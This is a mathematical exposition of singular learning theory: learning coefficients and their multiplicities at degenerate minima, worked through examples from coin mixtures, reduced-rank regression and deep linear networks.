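A small ball around t = 1 contains only one of the two branches that cross, so the other branch cannot affect the local volume. The global coefficient is the smallest of the local ones, so it is also unchanged. Graziani calls the crossings nodes and the sharp points cusps. Other singularities arise from parameters that run off to infinity, and in a compact parameter region these also leave λ and m unchanged. In one of Graziani's examples, the parameters that produce a singular function form three separate families, each related by symmetry. All of them are good and d = 8, so λ = 4 and m = 1, the same as for a typical function of that network.

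A crossing in the space of functions therefore differs from the crossing in the product loss, where the branches of W₀ meet at the same parameter. A small ball around that parameter contains part of both branches, so m rises to 2.

Graziani's two theorems on full parameters do not cover the important case of minima where some hidden units are inactive or redundant. A network can have such minima when a smaller network could also compute the true function.

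### Exact values below half the codimension

Kurumadani has a formula for λ at some smooth points of W₀ that fail the Hessian test. Near a smooth point we can choose coordinates (θ, τ) in which W₀ is the set θ = 0, where θ has C entries. Let f = log [q(x)/p(x|θ, τ)], whose average over the data is K. Kurumadani assumes that, after further coordinate changes if necessary:

- The first derivatives of f with respect to r of the θ coordinates are linearly independent functions of the data.
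- In the other C − r coordinates, all derivatives of f of order below s vanish along W₀ near the point, and s is the largest number for which this holds.
- For every nonzero direction in those C − r coordinates, the order-s term of f is linearly independent of the r first derivatives.

Then m = 1 and

λ = ½ (r + (C − r)/s).

Under these conditions K behaves like a sum of squares in r directions and like the distance to the power 2s in the other, degenerate directions. Kurumadani interprets each degenerate direction as counting for 1/s of a parameter. The formula gives C/2 only when no direction is degenerate. Kurumadani first proved the formula for isolated minima, where C is the full number of parameters. The earlier example x² + y⁴ has an isolated minimum, with r = 1 and s = 2.

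If the order-s term vanishes in some of the directions, the formula gives only an upper bound. For x² + y⁴ + z⁶ it gives 1, while adding the three exponents gives the correct value, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 = 11/12.

For a statistical example, suppose someone picks one of two coins, tosses it twice and reports the number of heads. The coins land heads with probabilities ½ + θ₁ and ½ + θ₂, and the person picks them with probabilities ½ − τ and ½ + τ. If the data come from a fair coin, then near the origin W₀ is the line θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, where τ can vary because it doesn't matter which of two fair coins is picked. The codimension C is therefore 2, and half of it is 1.

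To first order, θ₁ and θ₂ both do the same thing, which is to shift the average number of heads, so r is only 1. Kurumadani replaces θ₁ by θ₁′ = θ₁ + θ₂(1 + 2τ)/(1 − 2τ), which is proportional to this shift, and obtains

K ≈ (1 − 2τ)² θ₁′² + 8 [(1 + 2τ)/(1 − 2τ)]² θ₂⁴.

With s = 2, λ = ½(1 + ½) = 3/4. The difference shows up at moderate distances too. When the two coins are equally likely, giving both a 60% chance of heads makes K about 0.041. Giving one coin 60% and the other 40% keeps the average at 50% and makes K about 0.0008.

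The formula does not apply at the point where both coins are fair and one has zero probability of being picked. A coin that nobody picks can have any bias, so a second branch of W₀ passes through that point.

### How common are Morse–Bott points?

For an overparameterized network with smooth activations and squared loss, the coefficient is N/2 at every parameter with zero training loss when the labels are generic. Here N is the number of training examples times the number of outputs. Cooper (2020), in *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks*, finds that after an arbitrarily small change to the data, the set of these parameters is either empty or a smooth manifold of codimension N. The Hessian has rank N there, so every point of the manifold is Morse–Bott. The constant-rank argument explains this, with Φ(w) as the network's N outputs on the training set, because by Sard's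 theorem the derivative of Φ has rank N at every exact fit for almost all labels.

A network with 1,000 parameters that fits 100 examples with three outputs each thus has a 700-dimensional set of exact fits, and the exponent for the training loss is 150 at all of them. With 200 examples, the exponent would be 300 if exact fits still exist. This exponent is half the number of fitted values. It is not the learning coefficient, which comes from the population loss and does not depend on the sample size. The set of exact fits also includes parameters outside W₀ that match the training data but give the wrong function elsewhere.

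Labels that come exactly from a smaller network are not generic, and whether the coefficient is half the codimension then depends on the part of the zero-loss set. Luo, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks*, study this case for a class of analytic activations that includes the exponential and almost every horizontal shift of tanh. The parameters that reproduce the true function on all inputs form W₀ for the population loss and make up finitely many flat branches. For each branch there is a sample size beyond which the other exact fits to the training data separate from it. The training loss is then Morse–Bott either almost everywhere on the branch or nowhere on it.

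Their example is a network a₁e^(w₁·x) + a₂e^(w₂·x) with two inputs and six parameters, and the true function is a single unit of the same form. W₀ contains two planes and a line. On each plane, one unit matches the true one and the other has output weight zero. On the line, both units have the true incoming weights, and their output weights add up to the true output weight. The training loss is Morse–Bott almost everywhere on the planes if there are at least four samples, and nowhere on the line if there are at least five.

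The Hessian test gives the same division for the population loss. On a plane, the network's parameter derivatives span a four-dimensional space, provided that the two units have different incoming weights. This matches the plane's codimension of 4, so λ = 2 and m = 1. The maximal rank for this network is 6, so a point can be Morse–Bott even where the rank is below its maximum. On the line of duplicated units, the derivatives span at most four dimensions but the codimension is 5, so the test fails, and λ is below 5/2.

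Luo and colleagues give the dimension of every branch in wider networks of this kind. A spare hidden unit with its own incoming weights adds one dimension per input, while one that copies another unit's incoming weights adds only one dimension in total. With two or more inputs, the highest-dimensional branches are therefore those without duplicates. Counting derivatives as before shows that the rank equals the codimension on these branches, so almost all their points are Morse–Bott for the population loss.

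## Why does the coefficient drop only at special points, and how many values can it take?

In the examples so far, a minimum is sometimes more degenerate than the minima around it, as at a crossing or a cusp, but never less degenerate than all of them. Comparing volumes proves the same for every analytic loss.

### Nearby minima are never more degenerate

Let p be a minimum, and choose a ball B around p small enough for the volume law to hold in it with the exponents λ(p) and m(p). Let q be another minimum inside B. Some smaller ball around q fits inside B, so it contains at most as much low-loss volume as B at every ε. If q had a smaller λ than p, or the same λ and a larger m, its ball would contain more low-loss volume than B for small enough ε, which is impossible. So q is no more degenerate than p, a property called semicontinuity. Lin uses the same comparison to show that a minimum never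 becomes more degenerate when the edge of the parameter region cuts off part of its neighbourhood.

The rule works in only one direction, because p can be more degenerate than q no matter how close q is. For the product loss (w₁w₂)², the point (a, 0) has m = 1 for every a ≠ 0, even when it is very near the origin, where m = 2. To give m = 1, a ball around (a, 0) must exclude the origin, so its radius must be less than |a|. The low-loss strip around (a, 0) has half-width √ε/|a|, which is small compared with the ball's radius only when ε is far below a⁴. At a = 0.01, the volume law for (a, 0) therefore applies only at losses well below 10⁻⁸.

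For any pair (λ₀, m₀), the minima that are at least that degenerate form a closed set. If a sequence of them converges to p, then p is also a minimum, and any small ball around p contains some of them, so by the rule p is at least as degenerate as those. This can bound λ at a point without any calculation there. On the loss w₁²w₂⁴, for example, λ = 1/4 along the axis w₂ = 0 away from the origin, so λ at the origin is at most 1/4.

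So if the minima with one pair of values fill a piece of W₀, every point on the edge of that piece is at least as degenerate as the points in it. For polynomial losses, the edge has a lower dimension than the piece. This is why extra degeneracy appears at single points of a curve, or along curves within a surface.

### Why a compact region has finitely many values

In each coordinate patch of a resolution, K is a monomial, so it vanishes on surfaces of the form uᵢ = 0. Some of these surfaces are copies of pieces of W₀, and the resolution maps the others onto smaller sets in the original parameter space. For each surface, uᵢ has a fixed power k in K and a fixed power h in the volume factor, so the surface has a single ratio (h + 1)/k.

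To find λ(p), integrate K^z over a small ball around p. The integral splits into finitely many pieces, one for each patch that covers points above p, and the monomial rule applies to each piece. For real z all the pieces are positive, so their largest poles cannot cancel. This gives a recipe:

- λ(p) is the smallest ratio among the surfaces that have a point lying over p.
- m(p) is the largest number of surfaces with that smallest ratio that meet at a single point over p.

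The function (w₁w₂(w₁ + w₂))² is zero on three lines through the origin. Its resolution has four such surfaces, which are curves in two dimensions: a copy of each line, with ratio 1/2, and one curve over the origin, with ratio 1/3. Away from the origin, a point on one of the lines has only that line's copy over it, so λ is 1/2. All four curves have points over the origin, so λ drops there to the smallest of the four ratios, 1/3.

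If the parameter region is compact, finitely many patches cover everything above it. With N surfaces and d parameters, λ can take at most N values, and the pair (λ, m) at most Nd. The actual number is often much smaller. For example, the resolution of the cusp (w₁² − w₂³)² has four surfaces, but three of them have ratio 1/2, so λ takes only the values 1/2 and 5/12.

The resolution also gives a second proof of semicontinuity for λ. The image of each surface in parameter space is closed, so an image that misses p also misses every point close enough to p. Moving from p to a nearby q can therefore remove surfaces from the list but cannot add any, so the smallest ratio can only stay the same or rise. For complex thresholds, *Variation of log canonical thresholds in linear systems* (2014) proves both semicontinuity and finiteness in the more general setting where the space and the function vary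 together.

On a non-compact region, the coefficient can take infinitely many values. For example, an analytic loss of one parameter can vanish to order 2n at each positive integer n, which gives λ = 1/(2n) there. A polynomial loss has finitely many values even on an unbounded region, because finitely many surfaces are enough to resolve it everywhere.

The order of K at a point narrows the range. At a point of order k, the earlier blow-up bound puts λ at or below d/k. For a lower bound, Mustaţă shows that the complex threshold is at least 1/k, and the real one is never smaller than the complex one. Therefore

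1/k ≤ λ ≤ d/k.

For even k, the loss w₁^k attains the lower bound and the sum of all the wᵢ^k attains the upper bound. The loss has order 2 at any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, so λ can be below 1/2 only where the whole Hessian is zero.

Different losses can produce infinitely many values. The losses (w₁² − w₂^j)² have λ = 1/4 + 1/(2j) at the origin, which gives 1/2, 5/12, 3/8 and 7/20 for j = 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the values fall towards 1/4 as j grows. Phong and Sturm proved that no sequence of two-parameter losses can have values that keep rising towards a limit, and *Log-canonical thresholds in real and complex dimension 2* (Collins, 2017) gives a more elementary proof. The only numbers that the values can approach without reaching are 0 and the fractions 1/N, which are the values for one-parameter losses.

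### Symmetries and strata

Suppose g is a smooth map of parameter space with a smooth inverse, and K(g(w)) = K(w) for every w. Since λ and m do not depend on the choice of coordinates, they are the same at w and at g(w). Both are therefore constant on the orbit of w, the set of points reachable from w by such symmetries. The argument also works if g multiplies K by a positive constant.

Neural networks have many such symmetries, including swapping two hidden units and rescaling a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. For (w₁w₂ − 1)², rescaling can move any point on one branch of the hyperbola to any other point on that branch, and changing both signs swaps the two branches. The whole hyperbola is therefore one orbit, so λ must be constant along it even though the curvature varies greatly. For (w₁w₂)², rescaling, sign changes, and swapping w₁ and w₂ divide the minima into two orbits, the origin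 and the rest of the axes. So at most two pairs can occur, and the calculation gave exactly two.

Symmetry and semicontinuity together can rank minima without a resolution of singularities. The rescaling symmetry moves the point (1, 0) arbitrarily close to the origin, so the origin must be at least as degenerate as (1, 0).

Graziani relies on the same principle for polynomial networks. The derivative has the largest rank the symmetries allow either at every parameter in a symmetry orbit or at none, so it suffices to test one parameter per orbit. Graziani also points out that the rescaling orbits extend to infinity, so any compact parameter region cuts through them, and some minima always lie on its boundary. If the only minima that fail the test lie on the boundary, the global coefficient depends on the boundary's shape.

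A stratum, a piece of W₀ on which λ and m are constant, can contain many orbits. For example, the strata in reduced-rank regression are the sets of factor pairs with given ranks. A stratum also doesn't have to be smooth. The loss (w₁² + w₂² − w₃²)² vanishes on a double cone. Blowing up the tip gives a ratio of 3/4, while the cone itself has ratio 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at every point of the cone, including the tip. Lin's conjecture about strata includes the claim that their connected pieces are smooth, and the cone is also a counterexample to that claim.

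### The exact answer for two parameters

For losses with two parameters, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues show how to find λ at every minimum. The loss must be a polynomial H with rational coefficients, or lie between two positive multiples of one. Group the factors of H by how often they occur:

H = c · H₁ · H₂² · H₃³ ⋯

Here H_k is the product of the distinct factors that occur exactly k times. At a zero of H where only one H_k vanishes and its gradient is nonzero, H_k can serve as a coordinate, as on the smooth part of the cusp curve. H behaves like the k-th power of that coordinate, so λ = 1/k and m = 1. Since a loss is never negative, k must be even at such a point, and the possible values of λ are 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on.

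The remaining zeros are the points where two of the H_k vanish together or one H_k vanishes along with its gradient. There are finitely many, because a curve without repeated factors has finitely many singular points. They include isolated minima, such as the origin for x² + y².

Each exceptional point needs its own calculation, which extends the diagonal shortcut used for the cusp. We first move the point to the origin. For every term xᵃyᵇ in H, we mark the point (a, b) and include everything above and to the right of it. The convex hull of all these regions is the Newton polygon, and the diagonal a = b enters it at (δ, δ). Collins shows that 1/δ is an upper bound for λ in any coordinates, and that some change of the form y → y + Q(x), or the same with x and y exchanged, makes the bound exact. The difficulty is that Q may be an infinite series. The method goes back to Alexander Varchenko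 in 1976.

The algorithm of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues builds Q one term at a time:

1. Find δ. If the diagonal enters at a corner or through a horizontal or vertical edge, stop with λ = 1/δ.
2. Otherwise it enters through a sloping edge. If the terms on that edge depend, apart from a monomial factor, only on z = y/x^p for some whole number p, write them as a polynomial in z. If neither this nor the same with x and y exchanged is possible, stop with λ = 1/δ.
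3. If no root of this polynomial has multiplicity above δ, stop with λ = 1/δ.
4. If a root b does, replace y by y + bx^p and start again.

Step 4 never requires a choice of root. Since δ is at least half the degree of the polynomial in z, at most one root can have multiplicity above δ. That root must be rational, because otherwise its algebraic conjugates would have the same multiplicity.

One of their examples is a linear layer with two inputs and two outputs whose weight matrix has rows (x + y, x²) and (x², y²). If the true function is zero, the loss is equivalent to the sum of the squared weights,

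H = (x + y)² + 2x⁴ + y⁴,

which vanishes only at the origin. The terms x², 2xy and y² lie on an edge that the diagonal crosses at (1, 1), so the first candidate is 1. With z = y/x, these terms give (1 + z)², whose root −1 has multiplicity 2. This is above δ = 1, so we replace y by y − x and get

H = y² + 2x⁴ + (y − x)⁴.

The edge now runs from y² to x⁴, and the diagonal crosses it at (4/3, 4/3). The terms on this edge are y² + 3x⁴. Dividing by x⁴ and setting z = y/x² gives z² + 3, which has no repeated root, so the algorithm stops with λ = 3/4.

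Without a further rule, the algorithm might never stop. For example, the loss (y − x − xy)² vanishes on the curve y = x/(1 − x) = x + x² + x³ + …, and each substitution removes one term of the series. The candidates 1, 3/4, 2/3, 5/8, … approach the correct value of 1/2 but never reach it. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove that the series of two different curves in the zero set must differ before the power (d_y + ½)d_x, where d_x and d_y are the highest powers of x and y in H. Once the substitutions reach that power, any root with multiplicity m > δ belongs to a single curve repeated m times, and λ = 1/m. Here the limit is 5, so the algorithm returns 1/2 after five substitutions.

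They also stack L copies of the layer described above, all with the same weights, and put a squaring activation between layers. For L from 1 to 5, λ at the origin is 3/4, 1/4, 3/28, 1/20 and 3/124. When the activation raises its input to the power r, all the values they computed fit the formula 3(r − 1)/(4(r^L − 1)). This is because multiplying the weight matrix by c multiplies the network's output by c^S, where S = 1 + r + … + r^(L−1). For this matrix the loss behaves like the one-layer loss raised to the power S, which divides λ by S. The five-layer case took 220 seconds with squaring, mostly to expand the polynomial, and did not finish within an hour with cubing.

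The exact values can serve as a benchmark for sampling methods such as SGLD, but the algorithm handles only two parameters and returns λ without m. Exceptional points with irrational coordinates are still an open problem, because moving them to the origin generally produces irrational coefficients. For larger models, one can freeze all but two weights and compute the coefficient of the resulting slice, if the loss on the slice is equivalent to a polynomial. In three or more dimensions, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues know of no algorithm for the real threshold that avoids a full resolution.

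### Where real and complex thresholds part

Algorithms can find the complex threshold in any dimension by computing the Bernstein–Sato polynomial, an algebraic invariant of K whose largest root is the negative of that threshold. Saito proved that the negative of the real threshold is also a root, but it need not be the largest, and no one has found a general way to tell which root it is.

A three-parameter loss of a type that Saito constructs makes the difference concrete:

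K = (x² + y² + z²)² + x⁶ + y⁶ + z⁶.

For real parameters, K behaves like the fourth power of the distance from the origin, so λ = 3/4. If the parameters can be complex, x² + y² + z² also vanishes away from the origin, for example at (1, i, 0). Along such directions only the sixth-degree terms remain, so K is much smaller and the threshold falls to 2/3.

With two parameters, λ is always the same over the real and complex numbers. At most one root can force a substitution, so that root equals its own complex conjugate and is real. The multiplicity m can still differ. For x² + y², m is 1 over the real numbers but 2 over the complex numbers, where the zero set is two crossing lines.

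Some theorems about complex thresholds fail for real losses. Mustaţă describes a stronger form of semicontinuity, first proved by Varchenko: a small change in the function cannot lower the complex threshold at a given zero. The real coefficient can drop under such a change, as it does in a normal model whose mean is w₁² + w₂² + w₃². If the true mean is 0, the origin is the only minimum and λ = 3/4. If the true mean is any positive number u, the minima form a sphere of radius √u, and λ = 1/2 at each of them. A small change in the true mean therefore replaces the minimum at the origin with more degenerate minima nearby. The complex threshold is 1/2 in both cases. For real losses, semicontinuity holds between minima of one fixed loss, but it does not extend to losses with different true distributions.

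Real strata can also end in the middle of a line. The loss (x² + y² − tz²)² vanishes along the t-axis. Near a point of the axis with t < 0, it behaves like the fourth power of the distance from the axis, so λ = 3/4. For each t > 0, the zero set also contains a cone with its vertex on the axis, and λ = 1/2 at the smooth points of this cone. Semicontinuity then gives λ ≤ 1/2 on the axis for every t ≥ 0, so the more degenerate points make up half of the axis.

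## How do the values depend on factor ranks in reduced-rank regression?

Reduced-rank regression predicts M outputs from N inputs through H hidden variables. The model is y = BAx plus Gaussian noise, where the H × N matrix A computes the hidden variables and the M × H matrix B turns them into outputs. Statisticians usually choose a small H, which forces all the outputs to depend on the same few combinations of inputs. The model is also a linear neural network with one hidden layer, and its smallest case gives the product loss (w₁w₂)².

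Let the true function be Cx, where C is an M × N matrix whose rank r is at most H. If the inputs vary in all N directions, we can use ‖BA − C‖², the sum of the squared entries of BA − C, as the loss. W₀ is then the set of pairs (A, B) with BA = C.

At each of these factorizations, λ and m depend only on three numbers: the rank p of A, the rank q of B and the rank r of C. The reason is symmetry. An invertible change of basis for the inputs, the hidden units or the outputs stretches BA − C only by bounded factors. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi recall that such changes connect any two factorizations of C with the same p and q. (For longer products, the ranks of all the partial products matter.)

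### One hidden unit

With H = 1 and C = 0, A is a single row a with N entries and B is a single column b with M entries. The entries of BA are all the products of an entry of b and an entry of a, so the loss is

K = ‖a‖² ‖b‖².

It vanishes when a = 0 or b = 0.

- Where only a vanishes, ‖b‖² is roughly constant and K behaves like a sum of N squares, so λ = N/2 and m = 1.
- Where only b vanishes, λ = M/2 and m = 1.
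- Where both vanish, K is a product of two losses in separate variables, so λ is the smaller of N/2 and M/2. The multiplicity is 2 if N = M and 1 otherwise.

With five inputs and two outputs, λ is 5/2 where only a is zero and 1 wherever b is zero, including at the origin. Setting the output weights b to zero takes two equations, while setting the input weights a to zero takes five, so a larger volume of nearby parameters has low loss when b is zero. With two inputs and two outputs, λ = 1 at every minimum and only the multiplicity m varies.

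If C is nonzero, neither a nor b can be zero. All the factorizations then differ only by rescaling a and b, and λ = (M + N − 1)/2 at each of them. For five inputs and two outputs, λ = 3.

### Removing the directions that matter to first order

For larger H, row and column operations separate the loss near a factorization (A₀, B₀) into a sum of squares and a smaller problem of the same kind. First choose bases in which A₀ and B₀ contain only zeros and ones, with at most one 1 in each row and column. Each hidden unit then has one of four roles:

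- r units receive an input and pass it on to an output.
- p − r units receive an input, but B₀ ignores them.
- q − r units feed an output but receive nothing.
- The other h = H − p − q + r units are idle, with no connection on either side.

Now let A and B vary near A₀ and B₀.

1. The p columns of A that started with a 1 stay linearly independent. A change of hidden basis that depends smoothly on A restores them to their original form without altering BA. The same p columns of BA − C are now columns of B minus constants, so their Mp entries can serve as coordinates.
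2. In the remaining N − p columns, consider the q rows in which B₀ has a 1. Each entry there contains a different entry of A with a coefficient close to 1. These q(N − p) entries can therefore serve as coordinates too.
3. That leaves a block with M − q rows and N − p columns. Subtracting multiples of the coordinates already found reduces it to a product B′A′, where A′ and B′ hold the weights of the h idle units and both vanish at the point.

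We can subtract in this way because of a lemma that Aoyagi (2025) restates in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*. If the functions in each of two lists are combinations of those in the other, with analytic coefficients, then the two lists' sums of squares have the same λ and m.

The first two steps produce Mp + q(N − p) squares, each of which adds 1/2 to λ. Write λ₀(M, N, H) for the coefficient of ‖BA‖² at A = 0, B = 0 with M outputs, N inputs and H hidden units. Then

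**λ = ½(Mp + Nq − pq) + λ₀(M − q, N − p, H − p − q + r),**

and m is the multiplicity of the smaller problem. If any of its three sizes is zero, the smaller problem disappears, leaving λ₀ = 0 and m = 1.

The number Mp + Nq − pq is also the rank of the Hessian. To first order, a change X in B and a change Y in A alter the product by XA₀ + B₀Y, and the matrices of this form make up a space of that dimension. So a factorization is a Morse–Bott point whenever the smaller problem disappears.

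A 2 × 2 example shows the subtraction at work. Let C = 0, let A₀ have a single 1 in the upper left corner and let B₀ have a single 1 in the lower right. The first hidden unit receives an input that B₀ ignores, and the second feeds an output but receives nothing. Nearby, a₁₁ and b₂₂ are close to 1, and the four entries of BA are

- upper left: b₁₁a₁₁ + b₁₂a₂₁
- lower left: b₂₁a₁₁ + b₂₂a₂₁
- lower right: b₂₁a₁₂ + b₂₂a₂₂
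- upper right: b₁₁a₁₂ + b₁₂a₂₂

The first three can replace b₁₁, b₂₁ and a₂₂ as coordinates. When they vanish, b₁₁ = −b₁₂a₂₁/a₁₁ and a₂₂ = a₁₂a₂₁/a₁₁, so the two terms in the upper right entry cancel. The fourth equation therefore follows from the first three, and λ = 3/2 rather than 2. The formula also gives ½(2 + 2 − 1) = 3/2, since p = q = 1 and there are no idle units.

### The Aoyagi–Watanabe formula

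What remains is λ₀, which takes a long series of blow-ups for general sizes. Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe carried them out in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation* (2005). Their result is the global coefficient, the smallest value of λ over all factorizations of C, together with its multiplicity. With

T = 2(H + r)(M + N) + 2MN − (H + r)² − M² − N²,

the four cases are as follows, with the last one split by parity.

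| Condition | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| M + H < N + r | (HM − Hr + Nr)/2 | 1 |
| N + H < M + r | (HN − Hr + Mr)/2 | 1 |
| M + N < H + r | MN/2 | 1 |
| None of these, M + N + H + r even | T/8 | 1 |
| None of these, M + N + H + r odd | (T + 1)/8 | 2 |

Factorizations with p = q = r attain this minimum. In any factorization of the form above, if B₀ maps a hidden unit's input to zero, shrinking the unit's incoming weights toward zero leaves the product equal to C. So does shrinking the outgoing weights of a unit that receives no input. In the limit both ranks fall to r, and by semicontinuity the limit is at least as degenerate as the original factorization.

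When C = 0, the limit is the origin, so setting r = 0 in the table gives λ₀. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) uses the same shortcut for homogeneous polynomials in general. If one of the three sizes exceeds the sum of the other two, λ₀ is half the product of the two smaller sizes. For M = N = H = d, λ₀ is 3d²/8 when d is even and (3d² + 1)/8 when d is odd. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) cites these values as a case where a general upper bound, here d²/2, is strict.

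### Two by two

When M = N = H = 2 and C = 0, B must send the image of A to zero, so p + q is at most 2. This leaves six rank pairs (p, q). The sizes of the smaller problem are listed in the order outputs, inputs, hidden units.

| Rank of A | Rank of B | ½(Mp + Nq − pq) | Smaller problem | λ₀ | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0, 2, 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
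| 1 | 1 | 3/2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 1 |

λ = 2 where one factor is zero and the other is invertible, and λ = 3/2 everywhere else. If A is invertible, we can use the four entries of BA as coordinates in place of B, and the loss becomes a sum of four squares. Once A loses rank, the entries of BA are no longer independent to first order.

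The Hessian has rank 3 where both factors have rank 1, rank 2 where one factor has rank 1 and the other is zero, and rank 0 at the origin, but λ is 3/2 at all of these points.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) describes the most degenerate parameters of linear networks with equal widths as having multiplicity above one. The 2 × 2 case is an exception because M + N + H + r = 6 is even at the origin, so the formula gives m = 1 there.

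### Three by three

When M = N = H = 3 and C = 0, p + q is at most 3, so there are ten rank pairs (p, q). Swapping A and B does not change the values, so the table lists (p, q) and (q, p) as one entry.

| Ranks of the two factors | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 9/2 | 1 |
| 2 and 1 | 7/2 | 1 |
| 2 and 0 | 7/2 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 7/2 | 2 |
| 1 and 0 | 7/2 | 2 |
| 0 and 0 | 7/2 | 2 |

Here m varies among the points with the smallest λ. When the factors have ranks 2 and 1, there are no idle units, so λ = ½(6 + 3 − 2) = 7/2 and m = 1. When both factors have rank 1, the sum of squares contributes ½(3 + 3 − 1) = 5/2, and one idle unit remains, with two inputs and two outputs. The one-unit example gives λ₀ = 1 and m = 2 for this smaller problem, so λ is again 5/2 + 1 = 7/2, but the volume law has an extra logarithmic factor.

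### Where half the codimension comes in

The coefficient equals half the codimension of W₀ at every point in both tables. For the 2 × 2 case, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi list three irreducible components of W₀. The sets A = 0 and B = 0 each have codimension 4. The third component, where both determinants vanish and BA = 0, has codimension 3. It contains every minimum except those with an invertible factor, which matches the values of 3/2 on this component and 2 elsewhere.

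The same count works for all sizes and also explains the parity rule. If H + r is at most M + N, each component of W₀ corresponds to the factorizations without idle units in which A has some rank s and B has some rank t, with s + t = H + r. These factorizations are Morse–Bott points, so the component has codimension Ms + Nt − st. It also contains all factorizations in which A has rank at most s and B has rank at most t.

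Substituting t = H + r − s turns the codimension into

s² − (H + r + N − M)s + N(H + r),

a parabola in s whose lowest point is at s = (H + r + N − M)/2. If M + N + H + r is even, this is a whole number, and one component has the smallest codimension. If the sum is odd, the lowest point falls halfway between two whole numbers. The two neighbouring components then tie, with a codimension ¼ above the bottom of the parabola, and this is the source of the extra 1/8 in λ. The formula gives m = 2 where the tied components cross. In the first two rows of the formula's table, the lowest point lies outside the allowed range of s, so the best component is at the end of the range. If H + r exceeds M + N, idle units are unavoidable and W₀ has a single component of codimension MN.

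For three-by-three matrices with C = 0, the components have (s, t) equal to (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 3), with codimensions 9, 7, 7 and 9. Both components of codimension 7 pass through a point exactly when neither factor has rank above 1, and these points have m = 2. When the factors have ranks 2 and 0, only one of these two components passes through the point.

Applying the count to the smaller problem in the reduction formula shows that λ at a point is half the smallest codimension among the components through that point. This proves the two-factor case of the local rule that Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi expect for linear networks of any depth.

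Small matrices hide how finely λ can vary. With M = N = H = 100 and C = 0, let s be the largest of p, q and 50. Then

λ = 5000 − s(100 − s)/2.

λ is 3750 when neither factor has rank above 50. It rises to 4550 when one factor has rank 90 and to 5000 when one is invertible. Across the minima, λ takes 51 different values. Since M + N + H + r is even, m = 1 at all of these minima. The network has 20,000 parameters, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 10,000.

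### Changing the factorization or changing C

The table gives the pair (λ, m) for three-by-three matrices and allows two comparisons that are easy to confuse. One is between different factorizations of a fixed C, which are minima of the same loss. The other is between the global coefficients for different matrices C, which belong to different true functions.

| Rank of C | Most degenerate factorizations | Least degenerate factorizations |
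|---|---|---|
| 0 | (7/2, 2) | (9/2, 1) |
| 1 | (4, 1) | (9/2, 1) |
| 2 | (9/2, 2) | (9/2, 1) |
| 3 | (9/2, 1) | (9/2, 1) |

Each row compares minima of one loss. In the middle column, the global coefficient grows with the rank of C, and in this sense a low-rank target is simpler for this model. A small change in C can raise its rank but never lower it, so it cannot reduce the global coefficient, whereas a small change could do so in the normal model with mean w₁² + w₂² + w₃².

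The coefficient λ can be high at a particular minimum even when the target has low rank. If A = 0 and B is invertible, the network computes the zero function, which has rank 0, but λ is 9/2, the same as for a network that computes an invertible C. The coefficient can fall to 7/2 without a change in the function only if B also loses rank.

The ranks of the factors do not determine the values either, because r also depends on how the factors align. Suppose A and B each have a single 1 in the upper left corner. Their product has rank 1, and the pair (λ, m) is (4, 1). Moving the 1 in B to the second column makes the product zero, and the pair becomes (7/2, 2). Both factors still have rank 1, but the two settings are minima of different losses, so the lower λ in the second setting does not show how either setting compares with other factorizations of its own C.

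λ and m can vary across the factorizations of C only if its rank r is less than each of M, N and H. If r equals any of them, one size of the smaller problem is zero at every factorization, so every minimum is Morse–Bott. λ is then r(M + N − r)/2 if r = H, and MN/2 if r = M or r = N.

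## What changes when a linear network has more than two layers?

A deep linear network passes its input through several linear layers with no activation function between them. If layer k multiplies its input by the matrix A_k, a network with L layers gives the model y = A_L⋯A₂A₁x plus Gaussian noise. Let d₀ be the number of inputs, d_L the number of outputs and d₁, …, d_{L−1} the numbers of hidden units in each layer. The true function is Cx, where the rank r of C is at most the smallest d_k, and the loss is equivalent to ‖A_L⋯A₁ − C‖².

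If the hidden layers are wide enough, extra layers do not let the network represent new functions, but they change the geometry of W₀. W₀ is a single point in a one-layer network, but with several layers it usually consists of many intersecting pieces. The ranks of the individual layers also no longer determine λ and m.

Biases make little difference, so the rest of this section omits them. Together they add one constant vector to the output, which the last layer's bias can set freely. Aoyagi shows that they therefore raise λ by half the number of outputs and leave m unchanged.

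### Rank patterns

The input is level 0, and the output of layer k is level k. Let r_ij be the rank of A_j⋯A_{i+1}, the map from level i to level j, and set r_ii = d_i. These numbers form the *rank pattern*. For three layers, it contains the ranks of A₁, A₂ and A₃, the partial products A₂A₁ and A₃A₂, and the full product, whose rank is r at every minimum.

Two minima with the same rank pattern have the same λ and m. To see why, we can use Gabriel's theorem on chains of linear maps to choose bases at all levels so that each A_k contains only zeros and ones, with at most one 1 in each row and column. The network then splits into separate threads, each running through one unit per level from some level i to some level j. The r threads that run from input to output determine the function the network computes, and the others start after the input or end before the output.

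The pattern determines how many threads of each kind there are. Since r_ij counts the threads that include both level i and level j, the number that start exactly at i and end exactly at j is

r_ij − r_{i−1,j} − r_{i,j+1} + r_{i−1,j+1},

where a rank with an index outside the range 0 to L counts as zero. Two minima with the same pattern thus have the same threads, so changes of basis turn one into the other. The changes at hidden levels cancel in the product, and those at the input and output alter the loss only by bounded factors, as with two layers. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi use these changes of basis to divide W₀ into finitely many strata, one for each possible pattern.

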